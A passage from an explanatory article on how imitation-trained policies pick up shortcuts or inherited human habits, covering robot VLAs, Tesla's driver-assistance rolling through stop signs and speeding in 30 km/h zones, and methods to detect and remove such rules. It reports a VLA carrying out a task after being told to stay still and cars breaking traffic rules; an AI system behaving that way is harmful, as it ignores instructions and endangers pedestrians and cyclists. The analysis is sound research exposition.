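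Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models could still locate objects by moving a wine bottle and measuring *attention*, the weights that determine how much one part of a network's input draws on another. They checked which parts of the image the words "wine bottle" drew on. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which all three π models descend, attention shifted to the bottle's new position. It also shifted in π0.5, where the share on the moved bottle rose from 0% to 30%, but not in π0 or π0-FAST. This difference existed before the models were fine-tuned on LIBERO, so it must have come from earlier robot training.

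An instruction can influence the arm directly or through the image, by marking where the named object is. Attention shows where a network draws information from, but not whether that information affects the movement, so Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately in π0.5. Under a stricter count that excluded lucky hits, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. It never reached the object when they blocked the route through the image, but did so in 64 episodes when they blocked the direct route.

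π0.5 can often locate the moved object and partly uses that information, but the direct route from the object's name to its old place usually overrides it. In a larger test, strengthening the image route while suppressing the direct one raised the share of moved objects π0.5 reached from 22.0% to 52.6%. Blocking either route made no difference for π0, which fits the evidence that it had lost the information about where the object was. The failures therefore seem to come from lost information in π0 and overridden information in π0.5.

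Blocking the direct route hardly affected π0.5 in the original scenes, where it still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. The object is in the remembered place in those scenes, so the shortcut doesn't affect success, and no test on them could reveal it.

Robots can also copy a habit that the demonstrator really had. In Cowling's experiment, the arm never left its rest position, apparently because it had copied the operator's initial pause.

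### Rolling stops, programmed and learned

In simulated driving, cars that relied on substitute cues have stayed stopped at green lights and steered straight at a target point in the next lane. On public roads, Tesla's driver-assistance software has probably inherited a rule of thumb from human drivers, many of whom slow down, look and roll through a stop sign without stopping completely.

Tesla's engineers first programmed this behavior by hand. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a feature introduced in October 2020 let a car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The car did this only if the driver had enabled the feature, every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had a good enough view and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop. After two meetings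 with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in January 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update.

No policy had learned the recalled feature from recordings, so it was neither an inherited rule nor a substituted cue. The engineers may well have had human drivers in mind, but they wrote down the rule and its exceptions, so the regulator could discuss each condition with Tesla, and Tesla could turn the whole feature off.

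In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in a livestream and said that no line of code made the car stop at stop signs. It had learned from videos of people driving. Kothari (2023) describes in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* how the car slowed at one stop sign, crossed the painted line and drove on without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

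The 0.5% figure is vague. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first says about 5%, and his companion corrects him. The 0.5% also refers to drivers who stop completely at every stop sign, so the share of individual approaches to a stop sign that end in a complete stop could be much higher.

If only one approach in 200 ended in a complete stop, a perfect clone that sampled its actions would stop completely once in 200 approaches, while one that always took the most likely action would never stop completely.

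Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff says the company uses only data from people who "handled a situation well", according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that Philip Greenspun quotes. Human graders looked for driving worthy of "a five-star Uber driver". Such grading would remove reckless or clumsy driving, but a smooth, careful roll through an empty intersection might earn a high grade. If the 0.5% figure for full stops applied to each approach to a stop sign, graders who rejected every rolling stop would have to discard 199 of every 200 recordings of stop signs.

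Stop signs still seem relatively difficult in Tesla's more recent European figures. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, reports tests on fixed routes in six cities between June and November 2025. A test failed if the safety driver had to take over to keep the car safe or legal.

| Situation | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 99.66% |
| Intersection | 73,230 | 99.22% |
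| Roundabout | 6,974 | 98.94% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 97.51% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 92.94% |
| Avoiding a bus lane | 1,329 | 92.85% |

Tesla classes none of these failures as safety-critical. The low pass rate at stop signs would make sense if some of the human habit had survived the special training. But the figures don't show what the car did wrong in the 191 failed tests, and it may sometimes have missed the sign or failed to yield.

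Some departures from traffic rules may have been Tesla's choice rather than the drivers'. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* summarizes a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former employees who labeled training videos. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* quotes some of them as saying that managers had told them to ignore signs forbidding U-turns or turns on red. One former worker thought the aim was to make the system drive like a human. If these accounts are accurate, a car could ignore such signs even if every driver in the recordings had obeyed them.

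Other failures can't yet be placed in either category. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had driven through red lights with the system on, in some cases after coming to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Few drivers stop at a red light and then deliberately drive through it, so copying seems unlikely to explain these cases. But an outside observer couldn't tell whether a car had responded to the wrong cue or misread the signal, and NHTSA's notice doesn't identify the cause.

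### Driving at the speed of traffic

In its European application, Tesla describes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, as a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". The driver has to supervise it at all times. Tesla argues that such a network is incompatible with regulations that prescribe fixed rules, and asks for five exemptions from the UN regulation on driver assistance. One would let the car match the speed of surrounding traffic in certain cases, even above the speed limit it has detected.

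To support this request, Tesla analyzed 708 randomly chosen moments from its European test fleet. In each, the car was already exceeding the speed limit it had detected, and at least one other vehicle was traveling in the same direction ahead or behind. Excluding slow traffic left 680 cases. The car exceeded the median speed of the surrounding vehicles in 12 of them and never exceeded the speed of the fastest vehicle.

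This shows that the test cars rarely outpaced other traffic, but not that exceeding the limit was safe. The sample leaves out empty roads, where there is no traffic to match. A car can also stay below the median speed while everyone is driving far too fast. A vehicle behind the Tesla may have adjusted its speed to the Tesla's, which would make the two speeds agree automatically.

Tesla also presents the analysis as evidence that the function corrects wrongly detected limits, for example where the car has missed a sign. This justification differs from keeping up with traffic, because the car isn't breaking any rule if the true limit is higher than the detected one. The criteria for choosing the 708 moments don't separate these cases from real speeding.

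In September 2026, a road safety group tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving around Brussels and found that it broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*). Machnig (2026), in *Tesla FSD*, reports that the car recognized the zones but often drove at 44 km/h, so missed signs can't explain the speeding.

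The car may have learned to speed in such zones from human drivers, which would make this an inherited rule. But engineers also limit how far the software may exceed the speed limit. At the time of the test that margin was 50% in Europe, and 44 km/h is 47% above 30, so the car may have been driving close to the maximum its settings allowed. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's request in November to reduce the margin to 10%. A new test on the same streets could help separate the two influences. If the car now drives at 33 km/h wherever it used to drive at 44, the network probably still favors a higher speed and the setting is limiting it.

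### When is it safer to break the written rule?

The case for following human custom is strongest where obeying the rule would be dangerous. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach* reports that Shroff showed Musk a car finding its way past trash bins, upturned traffic cones and debris, breaking some rules where necessary. A driver who refused to cross a lane marking to avoid an obstacle would defeat the purpose of the rule.

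Speed is harder to judge. Tesla argues that a car driving much more slowly than the traffic around it is itself a risk. That is plausible on a busy highway, where the main danger is a collision between vehicles traveling in the same direction. In a 30 km/h zone, the limit mostly protects pedestrians and cyclists, who gain nothing from a car that keeps pace with other cars.

As a rough calculation, suppose a child steps into the road, and the car takes one second to react and then slows by 7 meters per second every second. A car traveling at 30 km/h stops after about 13 meters. At that point, a car that started at 44 km/h has barely begun to brake and is still doing about 42 km/h. A car that started at 33 km/h, the most that a 10% margin allows, is doing about 18 km/h.

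The argument over rolling stops is similar. After the 2022 recall, Musk said "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Claims Journal, *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs*, 2022). In the recall report, Tesla accepted that entering the intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, but said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

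Both positions can be right about different cars. A slow roll adds little risk if the car reliably detects everyone nearby, and the complete stop is meant for when it doesn't. The programmed feature at least had explicit conditions. A network that learned rolling stops from human drivers may have learned some of their reasons for stopping, but nobody can identify those reasons by inspecting the network. It may also have missed a reason that rarely came up in the recordings, such as a cyclist hidden behind a parked van.

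Tesla's accident statistics can't show whether customs such as speeding and rolling stops are safe. On North American roads, Tesla reports major collision rates 40% to 69% lower with the system on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The company acknowledges that it couldn't adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the drive, and that people choose when to switch the system on. A person also supervised the system throughout. Even if the software caused the whole difference, its better reactions in other situations could hide the harm from these customs.

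The European tests have a similar limitation. Tesla counted no collisions caused by the system in about 994,000 miles, but its trained drivers also had none in nearly 2 million miles of manual driving. The system's true rate of such collisions could still be as high as about three per million miles.

Regulators have so far allowed some departures from the written rules and refused others. Tesla disabled its rolling-stop feature after discussions with NHTSA, but in 2023, according to Teslarati, a US agency was studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate habits such as creeping at stop signs. RDW accepts a 10% speed margin, which the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, opposes. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) calls on the European Commission and EU member states to reject two of FSD's speed functions. Member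 states may vote on EU-wide approval on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

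## How can one find the rules a trained policy has picked up?

A road safety regulator who sees a car run a red light can examine little besides the car's behavior. The car's developer also has the recorded demonstrations and the trained policy, and may be able to question the demonstrators. That is enough to find many of the cues the policy relies on and to check whether the demonstrators relied on them too. Some methods need only a few extra rollouts, while others need thousands of rollouts or access to the policy's internal activity.

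### Comparing scores and removing inputs

Developers usually already have a held-out imitation score and some rollouts. If a policy predicts the demonstrator's actions well but performs badly on its own, that gap alone doesn't show why. The policy may be relying on a substituted cue, it may have reached situations that the recordings don't cover, or it may lack information the demonstrator had.

Dividing the rollouts into stages narrows the search. Cowling's two policies had nearly equal held-out errors but differed widely in overall success. Among rollouts in which the arm left its rest position, however, they succeeded in 71% and 73%. The weaker policy could evidently do the task once the arm moved, so its problem was starting. Cowling trained that kind of policy four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four versions started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten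 rollouts, although their held-out errors differed by only about 1%. A developer therefore has to test the exact policy that will be deployed.

An inherited rule may produce no gap at all. At the first parcel site, the tape policy does exactly as well as the worker.

Developers can also remove an input, train the policy again, and test both versions in changed conditions. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the VLA π0 on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder, all recorded at a table 80 cm high. The policy received camera images and the position of the robot's hand. The researchers then raised and lowered the table.

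| Information about the hand's position | Table at 72 cm | Table at 80 cm | Table at 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Corrected for the table's height | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Random errors of up to 5 cm added to the height | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Removed | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Removed, with wider camera views | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

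The operators presumably steered by watching the pen and the holder, so the policy had substituted the hand's absolute height for the cues they used. Every version succeeded in all 30 attempts at the original table, so ordinary rollouts would not have revealed the problem. The 17 successes at the higher table also show a drawback of removing inputs. With a normal wrist camera, the policy apparently couldn't always see enough to do without the hand's position.

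Retraining also may not reveal which input the original policy used. In the parcel example, if the company blots out either the logo or the tape and trains again, the new policy learns the remaining mark and scores 100%. Each result shows only that the remaining mark is sufficient. Correcting the reported height, as Zhao and colleagues did, is more informative because it changes an input without retraining the policy. De Haan and colleagues' search over subsets of features is a more systematic way of removing inputs.

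### Building a conflict test

In a conflict test, cues that always agreed in training call for different actions. The parcel company could build one by packing its own boxes. It would vary the tape, the logo and the contents independently, which gives eight kinds of parcel, and have both the worker and the policy handle them. Five of the eight kinds matter most:

| Test parcel | Right handling | Worker | Tape policy | Logo policy |
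|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, tape only | Gentle | Gentle | Gentle | Normal |
| Fragile, logo only | Gentle | Normal | Normal | Gentle |
| Fragile, neither mark | Gentle | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Sturdy, tape only | Normal | Gentle | Gentle | Normal |
| Sturdy, logo only | Normal | Normal | Normal | Gentle |

The company should compare the policy's choices with both the worker's choices and the correct handling. The first comparison exposes the logo policy, which disagrees with the worker on four of the five kinds, but not the tape policy, which agrees with the worker on all five. The second comparison exposes the tape policy's inherited rule, because that policy handles three of the five kinds wrongly. The logo policy also gets three wrong, so a company that made only the second comparison would know that both policies were faulty but not that the tape policy had copied its fault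 from the worker.

A small extension covers hidden information. The company packs pairs of boxes that look identical on camera, one with fragile contents that rattle and one with sturdy contents. If the worker shakes each box and treats the two differently while the policy treats them alike, she is using something the policy can't observe. Each kind of fault therefore has its own signature:

- With a substituted cue, changing the logo alone changes the policy's action but not the worker's.
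- With an inherited rule, changing the tape alone changes both of their actions, although the right handling stays the same.
- With hidden information, changing the contents alone changes the worker's action but not the policy's.

The company also needs enough boxes of each kind, because lighting and camera angle can change a policy's choices. If a policy handles all 30 boxes of one kind correctly, its true error rate for that kind could still be nearly 10%. When testing the worker, the company needs to mix the test boxes in with ordinary ones. If she notices the test, she may suspend her rule, as some listeners did when they thought the question about Detroit and Milwaukee was a trick.

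The most serious limitation is that someone has to suspect a cue before they can vary it. McCoy and colleagues could build HANS because they had thought of word matching. A company that never noticed the red logo would put it on all its taped test boxes or on none.

### Randomizing how demonstrations start

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, by Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), describes a way to screen many features at once using the first moment of each recording. In the middle of a drive, nearly everything the driver sees is statistically related to what the driver does next, because all of it has a common history. The first moment has no such history, so if the engineer also sets the starting situation at random, any relation between that situation and the demonstrator's next actions must be the situation's effect on those actions.

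The engineer first lists the variables that describe the situation, such as the position of a cart and the angle of the pole on top of it. For each demonstration, a computer draws their starting values at random, and the demonstrator takes over from there. The computer then decides which observed features to keep:

$$\text{keep } O \iff \text{for some } S:\quad S_1 \not\perp\!\!\!\perp O_1 \;\text{ and }\; S_1 \not\perp\!\!\!\perp A_t \;\text{ for some } t \le H$$

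Here $O$ is an observed feature, $S$ is a situation variable, $A$ is a demonstrator action, and the subscript gives the time step. The crossed-out symbol means "is not independent of", and $H$ is the number of steps within which the demonstrator should have reacted. A feature stays if some part of the starting situation is related both to that feature and to what the demonstrator does within $H$ steps. The method masks every other feature before training the policy.

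Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pole-balancing task. In the corner of the picture, they added a square whose color depended on the demonstrator's previous action. At the start, the color was almost unrelated to the cart and the pole, so the method masked it. A second test used a simulated two-jointed arm and a red dot that showed the previous action. In both tasks, the resulting policies did much better than plain cloning and nearly as well as policies for which a person had covered the cue, though a gap remained on the arm task. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the gap to the network that compresses the pictures, which probably hadn't separated the dot cleanly from the rest of the scene.

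The method identifies which visible features the demonstrator can't have been using, without examining a trained policy. It needs no reward and no further questions to the demonstrator, but it needs control over the starting conditions and new recordings made under them. If the parcel company randomized tape, logo and contents separately and recorded the worker's choices, the method would mask the logo and keep the tape. The new policy would then be certain to inherit the tape rule.

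This follows from one of the method's assumptions, that spurious information in the observations does not fool the expert. If so, no cue the expert uses can be a bad one. Pfrommer and colleagues also do not consider hidden information.

### Changing what the policy sees, stage by stage

The cue that matters can change during a task. A robot that moves a cup to a tray needs to find the cup first and the tray later, and may use a different shortcut for each. *What Matters, When?*, by Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), tests the stages separately. The researchers trained a policy on 100 scripted demonstrations of putting an object into a container, with nothing else in the scene. When the positions of both varied, the policy succeeded in 99.7% of attempts. They then added competing objects and containers that resembled the right ones in color or shape.

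| Added to the scene | Picked up the right object | Placed it correctly, once lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Three objects of the same color as the right one | 39.2% | 95.5% |
| Two containers of the same shape as the right one | 97.5% | 33.9% |

The policy seems to have found the object mainly by its color and the container mainly by its shape. It could still carry out the movements, since it nearly always finished the job correctly once it had the right object. The script that produced the demonstrations presumably took the positions straight from the simulator, so color and shape would both be substituted cues. Either cue was enough in training because there was only one object and one container to find. Chavan and colleagues caution that the difference between color and shape may be specific to the items they used.

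With a mixture of all the competitors, success dropped to 14.0%. Pasting artificial competitors into the training images raised it to 64.0%, and most of the remaining failures involved the container. On a real robot arm, the original policy succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts without competitors and in none of 20 with them.

Chavan and colleagues also looked at the policy's attention but treated it only as a clue. To check directly, they used a version of the policy that also receives a small picture of the object it should pick up. This picture evidently controls the choice, since replacing it with one of a competing cup raised the share of attempts in which the robot picked the competitor from at most 1% to between 35% and 91%, depending on the test.

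Researchers can also withhold visual information from a policy while it is moving. *DeRail* (2026) examines a VLA that kept performing a familiar manipulation even when instructed to stay still. To find out why, the researchers froze the camera images at the first frame, or erased the robot from one camera's view and froze the other. The results suggest that the policy was responding mainly to the sight of its own arm near the object and needed little of the wider scene. A demonstrator whose hand is already at the cup nearly always goes on to grasp it, so the hand's position predicts the next action well, whatever the instruction was.

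These tests are good at finding substituted cues, but they expose an inherited rule only if the demonstrator's own cue happens to mislead in the altered scene.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

A developer who has no particular cue in mind can start from the policy's failures and look for the demonstrations behind them. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Demo-SCORE:

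1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving several versions along the way.
2. Run each version and record which rollouts succeed.
3. For each version except the last, train a small classifier to tell from a single moment, such as the current joint positions, whether the rollout will succeed. Keep the classifier that does best on rollouts of the last version.
4. Apply it to every moment of every demonstration, and discard the demonstrations whose average predicted chance of success is too low.
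5. Train a new policy on the rest.

In two simulated tasks, the new policies' success rates were on average 15 to 35 percentage points higher than the original policies'. On four tasks with real robot arms, the average gain was almost 30 points. The method needs few rollouts. In one of the simulated tasks, the original policies succeeded 79.9% of the time on average, and the new ones reached 94.4% with 100 rollouts per saved version and 92.0% with ten.

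All the demonstrations had succeeded, so the method discards behavior that works for the demonstrator but not for the policy. In a marker pen task, for example, it dropped demonstrations that gripped the pen by the edge of its cap. Some simulated demonstrations relied on information hidden from the policy. A script sometimes held a peg and its socket in a way that blocked the overhead camera, which presumably made no difference to the script but left the policy without a view of the objects.

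The classifier learns what failed rollouts look like, which isn't always what caused them. *CUPID* demonstrates this with a bookshelf test where the white background caused the failures. An upper book can fall only when books are stacked, so stacked books are typical of the failed rollouts. Demo-SCORE appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book instead. Filtering on that basis would tend to remove the demonstrations that show how to handle a stacked book.

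Cupid approaches the problem from the other end and estimates how each demonstration affected the actions the policy took. The question is how the policy's average result would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. Answering it exactly would mean retraining the policy once for every demonstration. Cupid instead uses influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates the effect from the slopes of the loss. For one recorded step $(s,a)$ and one step $(s',a')$ of a rollout, the estimate is

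$$\Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a)$$

The rightmost term, $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a)$, is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters $\theta$ would most increase the loss on the recorded step. $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and thus how tightly the other data constrain the parameters. Together with the minus sign, these two terms give the shift in the parameters if the recorded step had slightly more weight in training. The remaining term converts that shift into a change in the log probability of the action $a'$ that the policy took in the rollout.

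The score of a whole demonstration $\xi$ adds up these effects over $m$ rollouts of $T$ steps each:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R_i}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

$R_i$ is 1 if rollout $\tau_i$ succeeded and -1 if it failed. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely. Suppose there are two rollouts, and giving a demonstration more weight would raise the total log probability of the actions by 0.1 in the successful one and by 0.3 in the failed one. Ignoring the division by $T$, the demonstration's score is (0.1 − 0.3)/2 = −0.1, so removing it should improve the policy.

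In the bookshelf test, demonstrations of pulling a book straight out in front of a white background scored lowest. Removing the lower-scoring half of the demonstrations weakened the link between background and movement, and the retrained policy reached the 84% success rate. Two other measures, which favor demonstrations that look consistent or high-quality, hardly improved the policy.

Cupid also found something closer to an inherited rule in another test, where a robot had to tuck a recycling bin into place. Demonstrators slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and lifted it in the rest, but the trained policy always slid it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable without changing how the bin looked, and the policy failed every time. Demo-SCORE couldn't help because it needs some successes to learn from. Cupid traced the failures to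 the sliding demonstrations, and policies retrained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

That worked because the rollouts took place where sliding fails and because some demonstrators had used another method. The parcel worker, by contrast, always follows her tape rule. If a fragile parcel without tape breaks, the demonstrations responsible are those of the 770 untaped parcels she handled normally, and she was right about 760 of them. Cupid ranks demonstrations but doesn't identify what the low-ranked ones have in common, so a person has to look through them and notice the tape.

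Cupid's scores are also approximate. They leave out interactions between demonstrations, and they are noisy with few rollouts, although 25 were enough for each real-robot test. Scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy.

### Reading the rule out of the policy

A developer can try to write a rule down instead of inferring it from failures. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) do this by imitating the model with a decision tree. They generate many artificial inputs that resemble the training data, record the model's answer to each, and build a small tree of yes-or-no questions that gives the same answers as often as possible.

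The method was applied to a policy that had learned to balance a pole on a cart by reinforcement learning. According to one small tree, the policy pushes the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least -0.286 and its angle is at least -0.071. This rule treats left and right differently, although the task is symmetric. An animation suggested that this was because the cart drifts left at the start, which gave the policy little experience of moving right. A person can see such a flaw in the tree but would be unlikely to find it in the network's parameters.

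A tree only approximates the policy, however. A larger tree chose the same action as the policy in 86.8% of test cases, so it could easily miss a rare but dangerous exception. The artificial inputs matter too. If they resemble the first site's parcels, almost every box with tape also has the logo, and a tree that checks for tape fits as well as one that checks for the logo. The developer has to generate boxes with only one of the marks, as in a conflict test.

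Policy capturing can estimate cue weights from the same artificial boxes, with the trained policy treated as the judge. If tape, logo and contents are varied independently and coded as 0 or 1, a regression on the tape policy's choices gives tape a weight of 1 and the other two 0. The worker's choices give the same weights, while the right handling gives contents a weight of 1 and the other two 0. We can tell that the policy inherited the worker's rule because their weights match and differ from those for the right handling. In the original recordings, tape and logo always occur together, so a regression could divide the weight between them in any proportion.

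An extracted rule is a hypothesis until somebody changes the cue and checks whether the policy's behavior changes. For example, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train agents to play Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. They then converted some of the agents into decision trees. One tree chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that their positions have a correlation above 0.99, so watching the opponent works almost as well as watching the ball.

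To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of the tree-based players and of ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play. The networks' importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that affect a decision, had looked entirely sensible, marking the ball and both paddles. A player trained without information about the opponent could play both versions, so hiding the paddle hadn't made the game unplayable. There was no demonstrator here, but the opponent's paddle is the same kind of shortcut as a substituted cue.

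Large robot policies take in images and have billions of parameters, so they can rarely be reduced to a small tree of readable questions. Researchers often use *probes*, simple models trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used the internal activity of several vision-language-action models (VLAs) to identify the type of instruction they had received, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when told not to do a task, the VLA π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Instructions mattered mainly when the scene left the goal open. Without instructions, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of attempts on one set of tasks, but in only 12% on another set where the scene didn't show what to do.

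Grant and colleagues also recorded a policy's internal activity during one task, then inserted it while the policy faced a different scene with a different instruction. Across 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. In tests on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm before inserting the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the object's old position, sometimes closing its gripper on empty air.

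The experiment supports a narrower claim than Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the policy stores movements as fixed coordinates and doesn't represent the task in terms of objects. Without the inserted activity, the same policy went to the object's new position, so it could use visual input. The researchers inserted the recorded activity into the last two of 18 layers in the part of the network that generates movements. The network may already have computed where to go before those layers, in which case inserting the activity amounts to replaying the old movement.

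Sparse autoencoders are networks that give a finer breakdown by splitting another network's internal activity into many features, ideally with one recognizable meaning each. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts the features of robot policies into general ones, such as "grasping", and memorized ones that respond only to particular episodes or objects. A policy that relies on memorized features might be following a coincidence in its training recordings.

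But such features are not a definitive list of what a policy uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model with different random seeds, and in one case only 30% of the features matched. Switching off a feature is also an inconclusive test. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature made no difference for 28% to 92% of the concept-task pairs they tried, depending on the policy, probably because several features carry the same information.

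Even a perfect readout describes only the policy. "Gentle if double-taped" and "gentle if red logo" look equally arbitrary in it, and only the worker's own choices can show which rule came from her. Information hidden from the policy can appear in the readout only through some visible stand-in.

| Method | Inherited rule | Substituted cue | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out score compared with rollouts | Missed where the rule works | Gap, but no cause | Sometimes a gap, but no cause |
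| Retraining without an input | Missed | Found if tests include changed conditions | Missed |
| Conflict test, compared with the demonstrator | Missed | Found | Found with look-alike cases |
| Conflict test, compared with the right action | Found | Found, but not told apart from an inherited rule | Found, but not told apart from an inherited rule |
| Randomized starts | Kept as a valid cue | Found | Missed |
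| Changing visual cues by stage | Found only where the rule misleads | Found | Missed |
| Tracing failures to demonstrations | Found if some demonstrators acted differently | Found by Cupid, misattributed by Demo-SCORE | Sometimes found |
| Reading out the rule | Visible, but origin unknown | Visible, but origin unknown | At most a stand-in |

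## What removes an inherited rule, and what does each remedy cost?

Finding the tape rule in a policy doesn't remove it. The parcel company could ask the worker more questions, alter the recordings, reward good outcomes, work out what she is trying to achieve, or teach the policy the reasons for careful handling. Researchers developed most of these remedies for substituted cues, and some have no effect on an inherited rule.

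| Remedy | Inherited rule | Substituted cue | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the demonstrator about situations the policy reaches | Stays | Goes, if the policy reaches situations where the cue misleads | Still missing, but the policy can learn to allow for it |
| Breaking the coincidence in the recordings | Stays, unless engineers hide the demonstrator's own cue | Goes, for the cues engineers vary | Still missing |
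| Rewarding outcomes | Goes where its failures cost enough reward | Goes where its failures cost enough reward | Still missing, but the policy can learn to be careful |
| Inferring the goal | Goes, if the assumptions about the demonstrator are right | Can return as a mistaken goal | Still missing, and can distort the inferred goal |
| Training on reasons | May weaken, if someone can state the reason | May weaken | Still missing, but a stated reason can reveal what to record |

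### Asking the demonstrator again

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, adds the situations the policy gets into to those in the demonstrator's recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and store the situations it reaches.
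3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

The demonstrator can also sometimes take control in step 2. Otherwise, early, clumsy policies may fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

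Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person demonstrated the steering. Behavioral cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell off after 15 rounds.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but they learned to escape once the planner supplied the actions it would have taken at those moments. They covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in a stage. Hidden information may explain part of the shortfall, since the planner could read the game's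 internal state and simulate the future exactly, but the policies were also very simple.

DAgger can correct a policy only if the policy reaches situations where its cue leads to the wrong action. A car that relies on the brake light reaches them because it fails to brake, which produces many frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off. The logo policy at the first parcel site never reaches them, because every parcel there has both marks or neither, and how the policy handles one parcel doesn't affect which parcel comes next. More answers from the worker would therefore not correct it.

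At the second site, where no parcel has the logo, DAgger works quickly. The logo policy handles every parcel normally, the worker says she would have handled the double-taped ones gently, and the next policy relies on the tape instead. It protects 100 of the 200 fragile parcels, up from none. Another round changes nothing, because the worker applies the same rule when she answers. DAgger's mathematical guarantee has the same limit because it only compares the policy with the demonstrator, so a policy that matches her perfectly would still break any parcel she would break.

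The result would be different if the company showed her the broken goods before asking for her labels. Suppose she then marks all 100 untaped fragile parcels for gentle handling, and their fragility is visible on camera. The old data contain ten similar parcels that she handled normally, so the loss is lowest when the policy gives gentle handling a probability of 100/110, or about 91%. DAgger removes the rule in this case only because the worker stopped following it before she labeled the parcels.

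This remedy takes the demonstrator's time and carries the risk of letting a faulty policy act. Santana describes the demonstrator's job as reviewing each action and supplying a better one if they disagree. In theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

### Breaking the coincidence

An engineer who suspects a particular cue can change the recordings instead. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, explain why more recordings of the same kind don't help. Let $d$ be the decision, $s$ the shortcut and $e$ the evidence the policy should use. What the evidence still adds once the policy knows the shortcut is

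$$I(d; e \mid s) = I(d; e) - O$$

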